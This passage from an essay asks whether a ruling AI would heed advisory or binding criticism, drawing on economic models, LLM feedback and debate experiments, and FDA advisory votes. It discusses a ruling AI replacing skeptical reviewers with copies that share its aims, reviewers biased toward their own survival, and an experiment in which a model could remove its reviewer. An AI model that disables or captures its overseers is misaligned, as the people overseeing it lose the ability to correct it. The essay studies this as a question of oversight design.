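| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

The AI does better by its own standards if it lets the reviewer decide, as long as the bias is below about 0.29. At a bias of 0.25, the reviewer's advice is worthless, but its decisions are still better than the AI's uninformed guess. A selfish ruler could accept this argument for decision rights, though it assumes that the reviewer knows t perfectly.

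But the AI would have to give up the decision for good. Once the reviewer had chosen a cut of 0.55, an AI that knew the bias was 0.05 could work out that t was 0.50 and would want to change the cut. If the reviewer expected this, it would exaggerate again, and the AI would go back to receiving one of three vague messages.

A ruling AI could instead reduce the bias by replacing the reviewer with a copy that shares its aims. In the model this is always an improvement, because a smaller bias allows more messages. But t is by definition the right cut for the AI's purposes. If the AI cares only about the average temperature, a reviewer that worries about the monsoon counts as biased. Replacing it makes the advice more precise but removes the one reviewer that objected to the goal. A reviewer that knows the AI may replace it is also biased toward whatever will keep it running.

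### What makes cheap talk better or worse

Even an unbiased reviewer can fail to influence the AI. If the AI expects the reviewer's messages to be meaningless, it ignores them, and the reviewer then has no reason to make them meaningful. Dean calls this a babbling equilibrium and notes that one always exists, so shared aims make good communication possible but do not guarantee it.

Small differences in attitude to risk can also limit communication. *Skewed Information Transmission* (Dilmé 2018) considers two parties who want the same action when they know the facts but disagree about whether it is worse to do too much or too little. They can communicate fully if the adviser observes the facts perfectly, but even slight noise in what the adviser sees makes their communication significantly imprecise. For example, a reviewer and a ruling AI might both want the right cut, but the reviewer might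 be more afraid of cutting too little. When the measurements of the ice are uncertain, the reviewer would then be biased toward a larger cut.

Dividing the work among several reviewers may make things worse. *Decentralized Advice*, by Feddersen and Gradwohl, models advisers who each hold a different piece of the information, where the pieces depend on one another. The advisers convey nothing when they all report to one decision-maker, but can convey everything when there are several. This counts against a single ruling AI that splits its review among many specialists whose aims differ from its own. Several parties with real powers, as in Madison's arrangement, might learn more from the same specialists.

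All these difficulties arise only if the AI can't check what the reviewer reports. Suppose the reviewer could prove the value of t by showing its measurements, and everyone knew it could. If t was very high, a cautious reviewer would show the proof to get a large cut. The AI would then infer from silence that t was not very high, so a reviewer who found that t was fairly high would also want to prove it, and so on down the scale. The AI would learn nearly everything despite the reviewer's bias. A reviewer can often prove an error of fact this way, but not an error of aim.

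### Votes that a manager may ignore

Shareholders often vote on proposals that management may reject even if a majority supports them. Levit and Malenko (2011), in *Nonbinding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, found that such votes generally fail to convey shareholders' views when the manager's interests differ from theirs, even though voting can in principle combine what many investors know.

For example, suppose nine shareholders vote on a proposal that is equally likely to be good or bad for the company. Each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. They all want the proposal if it is more likely to be good than bad, but the manager dislikes it and will accept it only if he is at least 90% sure it is good.

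If everyone voted according to their hints, a vote of five to four would make the manager 70% sure that the proposal was good, and a vote of six to three would make him 93% sure. He would therefore approve it only if it got at least six votes. A single shareholder's vote would change the outcome only if the other eight had split five to three in favor. If her own hint was unfavorable, there would then be five favorable hints and four unfavorable ones. The proposal would still have a 70% chance of being good, so she would want it to pass and would vote for it despite her hint. The other shareholders would reason the same way, so everyone would vote yes regardless of their hints. The manager would learn nothing from the result and would reject the proposal.

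A binding vote with a simple majority works much better here. One shareholder's vote then matters only if the other eight are split four to four, so her own hint should decide the outcome and she votes honestly. The shareholders would make the right decision about 90% of the time, compared with half the time for a manager who rejected every proposal. The shareholders have the same information in both cases, but they have a reason to reveal it only if the vote is binding.

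The AI government of Finnveden and colleagues, which asks many copies to judge a question, could have the same problem. Suppose the copies cared more than the ruling AI about avoiding damage, and the AI would cancel a plan only if an overwhelming majority objected. Copies that saw nothing wrong might still object, because their objection would matter only if many others had found a fault. This would not happen if the copies shared the AI's aims, since they would agree with it about how many objections should be enough to cancel a plan.

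### Why a helpful activist should be biased

Managers sometimes face an activist investor who can campaign to replace them if they ignore a nonbinding shareholder vote. Levit and Malenko found that the activist improves the vote only if his interests conflict substantially with those of the other shareholders.

The cost of a campaign is a plausible reason. An activist who wanted the same as everyone else would start an expensive campaign only if he was very sure that the proposal was good. If he had to be 90% sure, he would wait for six votes, as the manager did, and shareholders with unfavorable hints would again vote yes. But an activist who would also profit personally from the proposal might campaign when he was only 60% sure. A five-to-four vote would be enough for him, so the manager would give way at that point to avoid a campaign, and each shareholder could vote honestly.

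Under a singleton, the closest equivalent to this activist would be a body able to replace the ruling AI. If the AI's reviewers voted on the climate plan, such a body might make their votes more honest by being more hostile to the plan than they were. But that hostility would also make it more likely to replace the AI when the plan was sound.

In a summary of their work, *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, Levit and Malenko write that nonbinding votes can sometimes convey shareholders' expectations better than binding ones, and that shareholders might prefer them even when given a choice. This could happen if the binding rule sets a bad threshold and the decision-maker can be relied on to want the right thing. Suppose that a binding proposal needs six votes out of nine, and the manager wants exactly what the shareholders want. Some shareholders with unfavorable hints would vote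 yes to help reach six. If the vote were only advisory, the manager would act on five, so everyone could vote honestly.

### Leaving as a sign of sincerity

In the citizen's game, exit works because it hurts the government. In *Soft Shareholder Activism*, Levit (2017) found that exit can make advice more persuasive even when it doesn't hurt the listener. In the model, an activist with private information urges a company's board to change its strategy. The board prefers the existing strategy and suspects the activist of exaggerating. If the board ignores the advice, the activist can sell their shares, keep them or launch a public campaign.

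A credible threat of a campaign makes the board more likely to listen. So does a better price for the activist's shares, even though it makes giving up easier. An activist who can sell on good terms will insist on a change only if it is worth more than the sale, so the board can infer that the benefit is large. The other shareholders make the same inference when the activist campaigns instead of selling, and become more willing to support the campaign.

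A reviewer that can't leave has nothing to give up by staying, so its objections lack this evidence of sincerity. The AI's makers could try to supply a substitute, such as allowing each reviewer only a few objections a year so that it would have to save them for serious faults. This would work only if the limit mattered to the reviewer, and it would fail if a fresh copy of the reviewer started with a full allowance.

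Levit also considered a board that knows everything about the proposed change. The activist can then influence it only by revealing something about himself, such as how much he stands to gain or how strongly he believes in the change, because the board uses this to judge how seriously to take the threat of a campaign. A ruling AI that had studied its plan thoroughly and could read its reviewers' thoughts would act like a board with nothing left to learn about either the change or the activist.

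### Different beliefs and different interests

So far, the critic and the decision-maker have differed in what they want. They may also want the same thing but start from different beliefs. Kakhbod, Loginova and colleagues (2023), in *Advising the Management*, compared these two kinds of disagreement and found that adding advisers can have opposite effects in the two cases.

If shareholders and a manager differ mainly in their beliefs, each shareholder is more honest when others also give advice. A shareholder who is the manager's only adviser expects the manager's mistaken belief to persist, and is tempted to exaggerate to make up for it. If many others also advise the manager, the shareholder expects the manager's view to move toward his own, so he has less reason to exaggerate.

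Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, proved that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer, on average, to their own. Suppose the reviewer puts the chance of a fault in the climate plan at 90%, the ruling AI puts it at 10%, and an available test gives the right answer 80% of the time. On average, the reviewer expects the test to raise the AI's estimate to about 23%, and the AI expects it to lower the reviewer's estimate to about 77%. Both therefore have a reason to want the test.

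When interests conflict strongly, adding advisers makes each one less honest. If a manager has few advisers, a shareholder who exaggerates might push the decision further than the shareholder wants. A manager with many advisers reacts less to each of them, so they can all exaggerate without that risk. Kakhbod and colleagues conclude that an advisory vote is most useful on questions where beliefs differ. Where interests conflict strongly, it may take up time and money without informing the manager.

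Their work also gives a reason to value critics who cannot leave. Investors who think a manager's strategy is wrong tend not to buy the company's shares, so the manager hears mostly from people who already agree. Passive funds have to hold most public companies whether or not they like the strategy, and their presence can make active investors more willing to speak honestly too. A reviewer that can't leave the ruling AI is like a passive fund. But the AI could lose this advantage by replacing its skeptical reviewers with copies that shared its beliefs, because it would then hear mostly from advisers who already agreed, as the manager does.

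### A center that misjudges good advice

In all three main models, the decision-maker draws the correct conclusion from what it hears. The government knows whether the citizen will leave, the ruling AI knows exactly how biased its reviewer is, and the manager knows how much each vote should count. If the critic and the decision-maker also want the same thing, and neither expects babble, the second view is right and advice is enough.

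A center could share its critic's goals and still misjudge the critic. Suppose the reviewer has no bias, but the ruling AI mistakenly believes the reviewer's bias is 0.25. The AI would treat the reviewer's reports as worthless and cut the plan by half every time. Making the reviewer's aims more like the AI's would not help, because they are already the same.

The AI could also misjudge the evidence. Suppose again that it puts the chance of a fault at 10%, and that three independent tests, each right 80% of the time, all find one. If it weighed these results correctly, it would raise its estimate to about 88%. But if its climate model led it to think the tests were no better than coin tosses, it would stay at 10%, even after a hundred more tests. Kakhbod and colleagues come closest to this case by allowing beliefs to differ, but the managers in their model still update their beliefs rationally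 when they receive new information.

The citizen's threat to leave would work on such an AI, because the AI would only have to understand what it would lose by ignoring the critic. A binding vote by the reviewers would also work, because the AI's opinion of the tests would no longer matter. How often advice fails in this way depends on how well real decision-makers judge criticism, and these models assume that decision-makers judge it well.

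## What AI systems do with criticism, and what changes when it binds

People who hold the second view expect a ruling AI to accept sound objections because it would have no pride or job to lose. Today's AI models are in roughly that position. A model that gets a sum wrong has no obvious reason to defend its answer, so experiments can measure how often it accepts a correction under those conditions.

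### Good feedback and wrong answers

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models nearly ideal criticism. Three models from Meta's Llama family and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 tried problems from nine tasks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. When an answer was wrong, another model with access to the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The first model then tried again, up to ten times. The experimenters also estimated a ceiling, the accuracy a model would reach if it acted on all the feedback.

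The models generally stopped improving before they reached the ceiling. Even the best ended 15% to 25% below it on problems from AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians, and 3% to 8% below it on graduate-level science questions. A model could have found the answer to a multiple-choice question by crossing off options, but models often went back to the same one or two options after the feedback had ruled them out.

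Jiang and colleagues traced most of the remaining errors to models failing to use clear feedback, rather than to poor feedback. They tested several explanations, including overconfidence and unfamiliar subject matter, but none accounted for this failure. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

A low score in this experiment doesn't always mean that the model rejected the criticism. In one task the models had to multiply numbers using unfamiliar rules, and none got more than 20% right. They may have accepted that they were wrong but been unable to do better. The AI behind the climate plan would have an easier job, because it could ground the aircraft without knowing how to repair the plan. The repeated multiple-choice answers are stronger evidence against the second view, since the model only had to pick a different letter.

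Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems when the feedback explained its mistakes, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. Newer models seem to use specific corrections well. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted mistakes in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the planted mistakes when it received simulated user feedback, and 86.3% when it tried to improve the answer without feedback. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the figures were 77.9% and 42.7%. The chance that a capable model accepts a correct objection, *a*, may be close to 1 when the objection is this specific.

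### Recognizing the better answer

Models were worse at recognizing a correction than at making one. In 205 cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed a planted mistake when it revised an answer with feedback but not when it revised the same answer without feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the two revisions without seeing the feedback, and it chose the corrected one just 54.6% of the time.

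When the complaints came from real users, the judge preferred the corrected revision in only 34% of such cases. The judge could also call a tie, so 34% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The figure is less reliable, because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether a revision had resolved a real complaint.

The judge's trouble seems to come from blind spots it shares with the model it is judging. Gemini 3 Flash also judged pairs of revisions by the smaller model, where only one revision in each pair had fixed the mistake. It picked the right one 87.7% of the time when it could fix the mistake without help, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. A ruling AI could have the same difficulty with its reviewers. It most needs objections about faults it cannot find alone, and those are the faults it is worst at recognizing when it compares the old plan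 with a corrected one.

Language models that act as judges also tend to favor their own answers over those of others, which researchers call self-preference bias. Choosing the worse of two reports is different from refusing to acknowledge a demonstrated mistake, but a ruling AI with this bias could reject a reviewer's better plan even if it had no ambition or fear.

### Critics who are wrong

A center also has to resist bad objections. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested this with four small models and 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question, read the answers of six imaginary peers, and answered again. Sometimes three peers gave the right answer and the other three gave different wrong ones. Other times all six gave the right answer, or all six gave the same wrong one.

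| Model | Right answers abandoned, peers split | Right answers abandoned, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, peers split | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

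Overall, wrong peers led models to abandon 47 percentage points more of their right answers, while right peers led them to correct only 19 points more of their wrong ones. Qu and colleagues conclude that these models are easier to mislead than to correct. But the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, and the peers gave no reasons that might have helped it solve them. Mistral also showed the opposite pattern, gaining about 16 points from right peers and losing about 10 from wrong ones.

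The differences between models are more informative for the second view. Qwen gave way to almost any unanimous group (*a* close to 1), so with unanimous critics it would be about as reliable as they were. Gemma rarely gave way to anyone (*a* close to 0). Advice requires telling right critics from wrong ones, and neither model was good at that.

Simple remedies did not fix this. When the peers disagreed with each other and the experimenters labeled one of them a team leader or research director, models abandoned right answers slightly more often and corrected wrong ones slightly less often. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only when all the peers were wrong, and asking models to reflect before settling on an answer made them less likely to change it at all.

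### Debate and the martingale

If the critics give reasons, a model could judge their arguments instead of counting how many critics agree. Researchers have tried to encourage this with debates, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies with a majority vote on the copies' first answers, using two small models and seven tests on subjects including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic.

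| Average accuracy over seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate did better than voting on some individual tests, such as the medical questions for Qwen, but on average adding debate to the vote lowered accuracy. Longer debates generally did worse than short ones.

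Choi and colleagues explain this with a theorem, which an urn of colored balls can illustrate. Suppose that a copy's belief is an urn with three white balls for the right answer and two black balls for the wrong one. It gives the right answer with probability 3/5, or 0.6. It then reads the answer of an identical copy and adds one ball of the matching color. With probability 0.6 the new ball is white, and its belief in the right answer rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 the ball is black, and its belief falls to 3/6. On average, its new belief is

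0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

which is exactly where it started. The result is the same with more peers. If the urn holds S balls, a share p of them are white, and the copy reads n answers, it expects to add np white balls. Its expected belief is then (Sp + np) / (S + n), which again equals p.

Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, since each bet may win or lose money but on average leaves the total unchanged. A debate may end with all the copies convinced of the truth or all convinced of the error, but over many debates the average belief in the right answer doesn't change.

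Voting improves accuracy without changing what any copy believes. If five copies are each right with probability 0.6 and err independently, the majority is right 68% of the time, and with 101 copies about 98% of the time. But copies of one model do not err independently, so extra votes raise accuracy by less than this.

The theorem holds only if each copy's belief equals the average belief of the copies whose answers it reads, which is true at the start when identical copies all read one another. It also assumes that a copy adds one ball for each answer it reads, no matter how good the argument behind it is. This second assumption seems to me the most important, because criticism is supposed to work through the quality of its arguments. The experiments suggest that small models do something close to this kind of counting, since their average accuracy stayed nearly flat from one round to the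 next.

Debate corrected some copies, but it also talked others out of right answers. In one version, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop copies from changing a correct answer. This raised Qwen's average accuracy in five-round debates from 71% to 83%. A real debate has no answer key, so they also tried having copies keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This improved debate, but on average it still did not beat a plain vote.

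### Breaking the martingale

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried two changes that help human groups. The first was to draw ten answers from a model instead of five and start the debate with the five that differed most. This raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. The debate that followed was still a martingale under the theorem's assumptions.

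Their other change was to train the copies to state how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 10, and to take account of one another's confidence. This does break the martingale. In the urn example, suppose right answers come with more confidence, so that the listener adds two balls for a right answer and one for a wrong one. The expected belief is then

0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6 ≈ 0.63

and it keeps rising on average as the debate goes on. If the wrong answers came with more confidence, the same rule would lower it to 0.57. On a difficult science test that had played no part in the training, the two changes together raised Qwen's accuracy to 36.1%, compared with 33.5% for a majority vote, and Llama's to 35.2%, compared with 29.0%.

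In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge the arguments themselves. During training, a model saw two of its own attempts at a problem, usually with conflicting answers, and earned a reward if it then reached the right answer. In terms of the urn, the model adds balls after thinking about what it has read. If those balls favor the right answer more than its existing belief does, its belief in that answer tends to rise.

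Without this training, a round of debate among five copies of Qwen3-8B lowered their average accuracy on four mathematics tests by 0.6 points compared with voting. With the training, debate raised it by 4.9 points, from 56.7% to 61.6%. Most of the gain came from contest problems. Debate made almost no difference on an easier test where the copies were already right 88% of the time.

The benefit of further rounds shrinks quickly because each round adds less to a belief that already rests on many balls. The copies also read the same arguments, so their answers become more alike and their votes carry less independent information, like the votes of judges with correlated errors. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on most tests rose in the first rounds and later fell.

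These results favor the second view, because they show that training can make a model respond better to sound arguments. But both kinds of training used questions with known answers. Such training could make a ruling AI better at judging measurements and calculations. Whether the climate plan should aim at the average temperature or at keeping the monsoon has no known answer, so training on questions like that would reward whatever the trainers already believed.

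### A leader that asks when it is unsure

No model was in charge in these debates. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement closer to a ruling AI with advisers. A leader model first answers alone. If the probabilities it gave to the words in its answer suggest that it was unsure, it receives an objection from another model and tries again. It can then consult a supporter and an expert. The advisers can influence the leader but cannot overrule it.

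Yoa and colleagues argue that consultation is most useful when the leader is unsure and an adviser already has the right answer. If the leader is unsure about a share u of questions, the advisers it asks know the answer with probability r in those cases, and hearing it raises the leader's chance of being right by g, then advice raises its overall accuracy by at least

u × r × g

For example, if the leader is unsure 20% of the time, its advisers know the answer in half of those cases, and hearing it helps by 30 points, the overall gain is 3 points. This assumes that advisers who don't know the answer do no harm on average. In the experiments, the leader did better than a majority vote or an ordinary debate while using only about 1.3 times as much text as one model working alone.

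The arrangement saves effort by skipping the critics when the leader is confident. That makes sense for exam questions, but it would be dangerous for the climate plan. If the ruling AI were sure of its mistaken climate model, it would never consult the reviewer, and u would be 0 just when the reviewer was needed.

### The same review under two rules

Most experiments that give a critic more power also change what the critic does. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, separated the two by applying different rules to the same set of reviews. In each of 96 tasks, a reviewer assessed a proposal for one of seven policies, then recommended a policy. The right policy was the one that best served the whole group while respecting a limit that protected one member.

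Under unrestricted override, the reviewer's recommendation always took effect. Under the evidence rule, it took effect only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke the protective limit and that its replacement did not. A program checked the figures. Ali tested two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, on these tasks and on a second set of 96 about choosing public projects within a budget.

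For each task, Ali supplied a right proposal, one that broke a limit, and an acceptable one that was not the best. The table compares the rules on the right proposals and on the acceptable ones.

| Task and reviewer | Right proposals spoiled by unrestricted override | Acceptable proposals that override turned into the best one | Share of right proposals above which the evidence rule does better |
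|---|---|---|---|
| Group policy, Qwen | 85 of 96 | 2 of 96 | 2.3% |
| Group policy, Mistral | 85 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 6.6% |
| Public projects, Qwen | 57 of 96 | 49 of 96 | 46.2% |
| Public projects, Mistral | 39 of 96 | 84 of 96 | 68.3% |

The evidence rule spoiled no right proposals, but it also blocked every improvement to the acceptable ones, because these broke no limit. Both effects follow from the rule itself, and the experiment measured how large they were. The last column shows the share of right proposals at which the two effects balance when no proposal breaks a limit. For Qwen on the public projects, override spoils 57 right proposals for every 49 acceptable ones it improves, so the evidence rule does better if more than 49/(57 + 49), or 46.2%, of the proposals are already right. When a proposal did break a limit, the two rules led to the best policy almost equally often.

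A ruling AI would presumably be right much more often than 68% of the time, so it would do better to let reviewers like these overrule it only on evidence that someone can check. This supports a narrow form of the third view and counts against giving critics a general right to substitute their own judgment. It also agrees with Sah and Stiglitz's finding that a second judge's veto helps most when a bad decision would be very harmful.

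In 48 of the group-policy tasks, Ali then gave the reviewers an explicit choice to keep the proposal, replace it or pass the problem upward. Qwen became very cautious, keeping all 48 right proposals but also all 48 acceptable ones and 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 right proposals with worse ones, although it found the best policy for 30 of the acceptable ones. Neither model passed a problem upward. Giving reviewers the same power can therefore make them timid or reckless, which is close to what Madison feared from a president with an absolute veto.

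The experiment had no advisory version, in which the author of the proposal heard the review and decided what to do. It does show what would happen if the author ignored all advice, which is the same as leaving every proposal alone, or accepted all of it, which is the same as unrestricted override. When the models wrote their own proposals for the group-policy tasks, accepting all of Qwen's advice would have corrected 2 wrong choices and spoiled 7 right ones. The evidence rule corrected 1 and spoiled none. An author that could tell good advice from bad would have done better than either approach, but the experiment did not test whether Qwen could.

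The evidence rule also needs someone to decide in advance what counts as a violation. For the climate plan, the rule might ground the aircraft if measurements showed the ice melting faster than a stated limit, but it would not protect the monsoon if the only limits concerned temperature. Ali warns that an incomplete rule "can preserve the wrong objective very reliably."

### Orders to revise

Criticism can also bind when the critic can order the work redone. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand of Leiden University had teams of five AI agents write business reports on 43 laptops. Two teams covered each laptop. One team's manager could send work back for revision up to twice, while the other's could only comment. The teams otherwise had the same roles, instructions, data and models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

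Five AI judges rated the reports from teams that could only receive comments as more useful, giving them an average of 4.72 out of 5, compared with 4.62 for the others, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. The comment-only teams also used about a third less text to produce their reports. Both kinds of team wrote nearly indistinguishable first drafts, and in the 11 cases where the manager never used its power, the reports were no worse than those from the comment-only teams.

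The manager's orders to revise changed the writing more than the analysis. Revised drafts typically kept 88% of the previous text while adding qualifications, and the final reports contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". The agents had already copied nearly all the laptops' specifications correctly, so the manager had few definite errors to point out. Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should have the power to order revisions only when it can verify something rather than just offer an opinion.

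The evidence for the drop in quality depends heavily on the AI judges. When two people compared 20 pairs of reports, they preferred the one from the team without forced revision in 21 of 39 choices, hardly more than half. A program counted the hedging words, so the finding that hedging increased doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

This experiment gives a manager power over its workers, whereas the third view would give power to critics under a center, so it provides little evidence about whether such critics would improve the center's decisions. But it does suggest that if a reviewer could order a ruling AI to revise a plan but could not stop it, the AI might return the same plan with a longer section on uncertainty and still carry it out.

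### Critics with vetoes

A commercial system built by Isotopes AI comes closer to what the third view proposes. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's more than 50 AI agents, which carry out financial analysis. Some plan or write code, while others check the plans, code, charts and final results. Each checker can reject work in its own area and runs on a model from a different company than the agents it checks. Rejected work goes back for another attempt, and if attempts keep failing, the user has to step in.

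In 522 customer sessions, 130 results passed at the first attempt and the checkers sent back work in the other 392. Users eventually rejected the results of 41 sessions, or 7.9%. The company concludes that the checkers removed most errors before users saw them. However, that calculation counts every rejection by the checkers as a real error, and the company could not measure how often they rejected good work. Users may also have missed some mistakes.

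The company also compared the system with a single model on one accounting task, which was to find a $40 discrepancy in a set of invoices. The system was right in 18 of 20 attempts and the single model in 6 of 10, though with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance. When the experimenters asked the single model to check answers it had gotten right, it changed 3 of 5 to wrong ones. This is some evidence for separate reviewers, but not for giving them vetoes, because no version of the system had checkers that could only advise. Unlike a singleton, the system also had customers, and it depended on their being able to reject its results.

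A veto can fail without anyone noticing. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built an AI system to look for a proof of an open problem about error-correcting codes. The system counted a proof as finished only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all approved it. Twelve attempts reached this stage, and none passed. In 10 of them, one of the three models failed to return a readable review and the system recorded that failure as a rejection, so even a perfect proof could not have passed. The records looked the same as if all three models had read the proof and rejected it.

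A safe default for one reviewer, combined with a rule that all must agree, had produced a system that rejected everything. Rejecting the climate plan might be right if it was dangerous and could wait. If the plan was sound and the ice sheet was near its tipping point, a crashed reviewer could cause the disaster. Xu and colleagues suggest recording a missing review separately from a rejection and immediately alerting a person or system, but the recipient would then need the authority to decide what happens next.

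The same experiment shows why critics from several sources are useful. Gemini approved three attempts that GPT-5.4 rejected, calling one of them rigorous and complete. If Gemini had been the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution three times. No mathematician checked these attempts, and the experiment did not test whether a second Gemini review would have done as well.

Rejected work can also do harm later. The system kept a library of useful results for future attempts, and 24 of its 93 entries came from reviews of proofs it had rejected. Some were statements a reviewer had made only to show where a proof went wrong. Without that context, the system could mistake them for established facts in a later attempt. A ruling AI that accepted an objection might similarly store the wrong lesson from it.

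### Criticism in teams of agents

A ruling AI would probably consist of many agents, and criticism among them may fail before anything reaches the top. People often do less about a problem when they think somebody else will deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. AI agents might do the same.

In the product d × a × e, adding agents should raise d, the chance that somebody finds a fault, but d may fall if each agent assumes that another is looking. That would weaken the hope that having many internal critics would be enough. One possible remedy is to give a single agent a clear duty to look for faults. This duty is less than a decision right, since the agent could be responsible for finding faults without being able to stop the work. Supporters of either the second or the third view could therefore adopt it.

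One faulty agent can also damage a whole team's work, but criticism from other agents can correct many of the errors. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Huang and colleagues planted faulty agents in teams with different structures. Performance fell by 5.5% in teams with a hierarchy, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. Huang and colleagues then let agents challenge one another's output and added an agent to inspect it. These safeguards corrected up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

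Bad conduct might be harder to contain than mistakes. A veto can stop one bad action, but the agents and reviewers who saw it might still learn how to do it. A ruling AI could guard against this by keeping some reviewers away from the work until they judge it, much as Finnveden and colleagues proposed with fresh copies.

### From small models to a ruling AI

Many of these experiments used models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The leading models are far more capable, and some of the failures will probably disappear as models improve. A superintelligence would not get stuck on a high-school mathematics problem after nine explanations. The gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B in repairing planted mistakes already suggests that more capable models are less prone to some of these failures.

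Greater ability is less likely to remove a model's difficulty in recognizing corrections to its own blind spots. A better model has fewer blind spots, but it still judges objections with the methods that left the remaining ones. The martingale theorem does not depend on ability either, so it would apply even to brilliant copies that counted one another's answers, though they might be much less inclined to do so.

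The tasks also favored the critics, because nearly all of them were short and had answers that the experimenters could check. A ruling AI and its reviewer might disagree about a plan whose effects would take decades to appear. None of the critics had to persuade a model that its goal was wrong. No model under review could switch off its critics, retrain them or change the rule that made their conclusions binding, because the experimenters controlled all of this. In Ali's experiment, the evidence rule held because a program outside both models applied it.

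A more direct test of the dispute would give a capable model a goal with a known flaw and let a reviewer find it. The experimenters could present the same objection as advice in half the cases and make it binding in the rest. The task would include an irreversible step and a way for the model to remove the reviewer. The advisory cases would measure how often the model accepts a valid objection to its goal when it is free to overrule the reviewer. The binding cases would show whether the model respects a decision it still believes is wrong when it could get around it.

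## Advisory and binding bodies in human institutions

Drug regulators, company boards and government departments regularly hear criticism that they are free to ignore. Some of them, or outside observers, count how often they follow it. These counts are a rough measure of how often people accept an objection (the *a* in d × a × e) when they have real decisions to make and something to lose by admitting a mistake. The measure is rough because the counts include mistaken objections as well as correct ones.

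### A regulator and its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. Before some of these decisions, it convenes an advisory committee, made up mostly of outside experts, who meet in public and vote. The votes do not bind the FDA. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared the votes with the FDA's actions on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021. The FDA acted in line with 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. For new drugs, the rate of agreement depends on how long after the vote one checks.

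| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed, one year later | FDA agreed, by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favor | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The totals on the right are smaller because they leave out eight votes that a later vote replaced.

By 2022 the FDA had approved a third of the drugs that its advisers had voted against. The median wait for approval after a negative vote was 700 days, long enough for a company to run another trial, compared with 74 days after a positive vote. The FDA seldom asked the committee to look again, but in all eight cases where it did, the second vote was in favor, and in six of them the committee reversed its earlier position. The advisers might have supported some of the other approvals too if they had seen the later evidence, so the FDA may not have been overruling them in those cases.

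Earlier research seems to show the opposite. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* covers 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the advice 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than its advisers. The study followed each decision for only a year, which probably explains much of the difference, because the FDA sometimes hesitates at first when its advisers would go ahead but approves drugs they opposed over several years.

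Joseph Ross, who led the earlier research, told MedCity News (2019) that only a divided vote predicted disagreement between the FDA and its advisory committees. Media attention and advisers' conflicts of interest did not. The FDA may find a united committee more persuasive, or the cases that divide committees may also be difficult for the FDA.

Agreement of 88% also overstates the advisers' influence, because the FDA and its committees both favor most new drugs. If the FDA had approved the same number of drugs without looking at the votes, it would still have agreed with the committees about 62% of the time. Daval and colleagues offer explanations other than influence for the rest: the advisers may be good at predicting what the FDA was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organize a committee in a way that favors the answer it wants.

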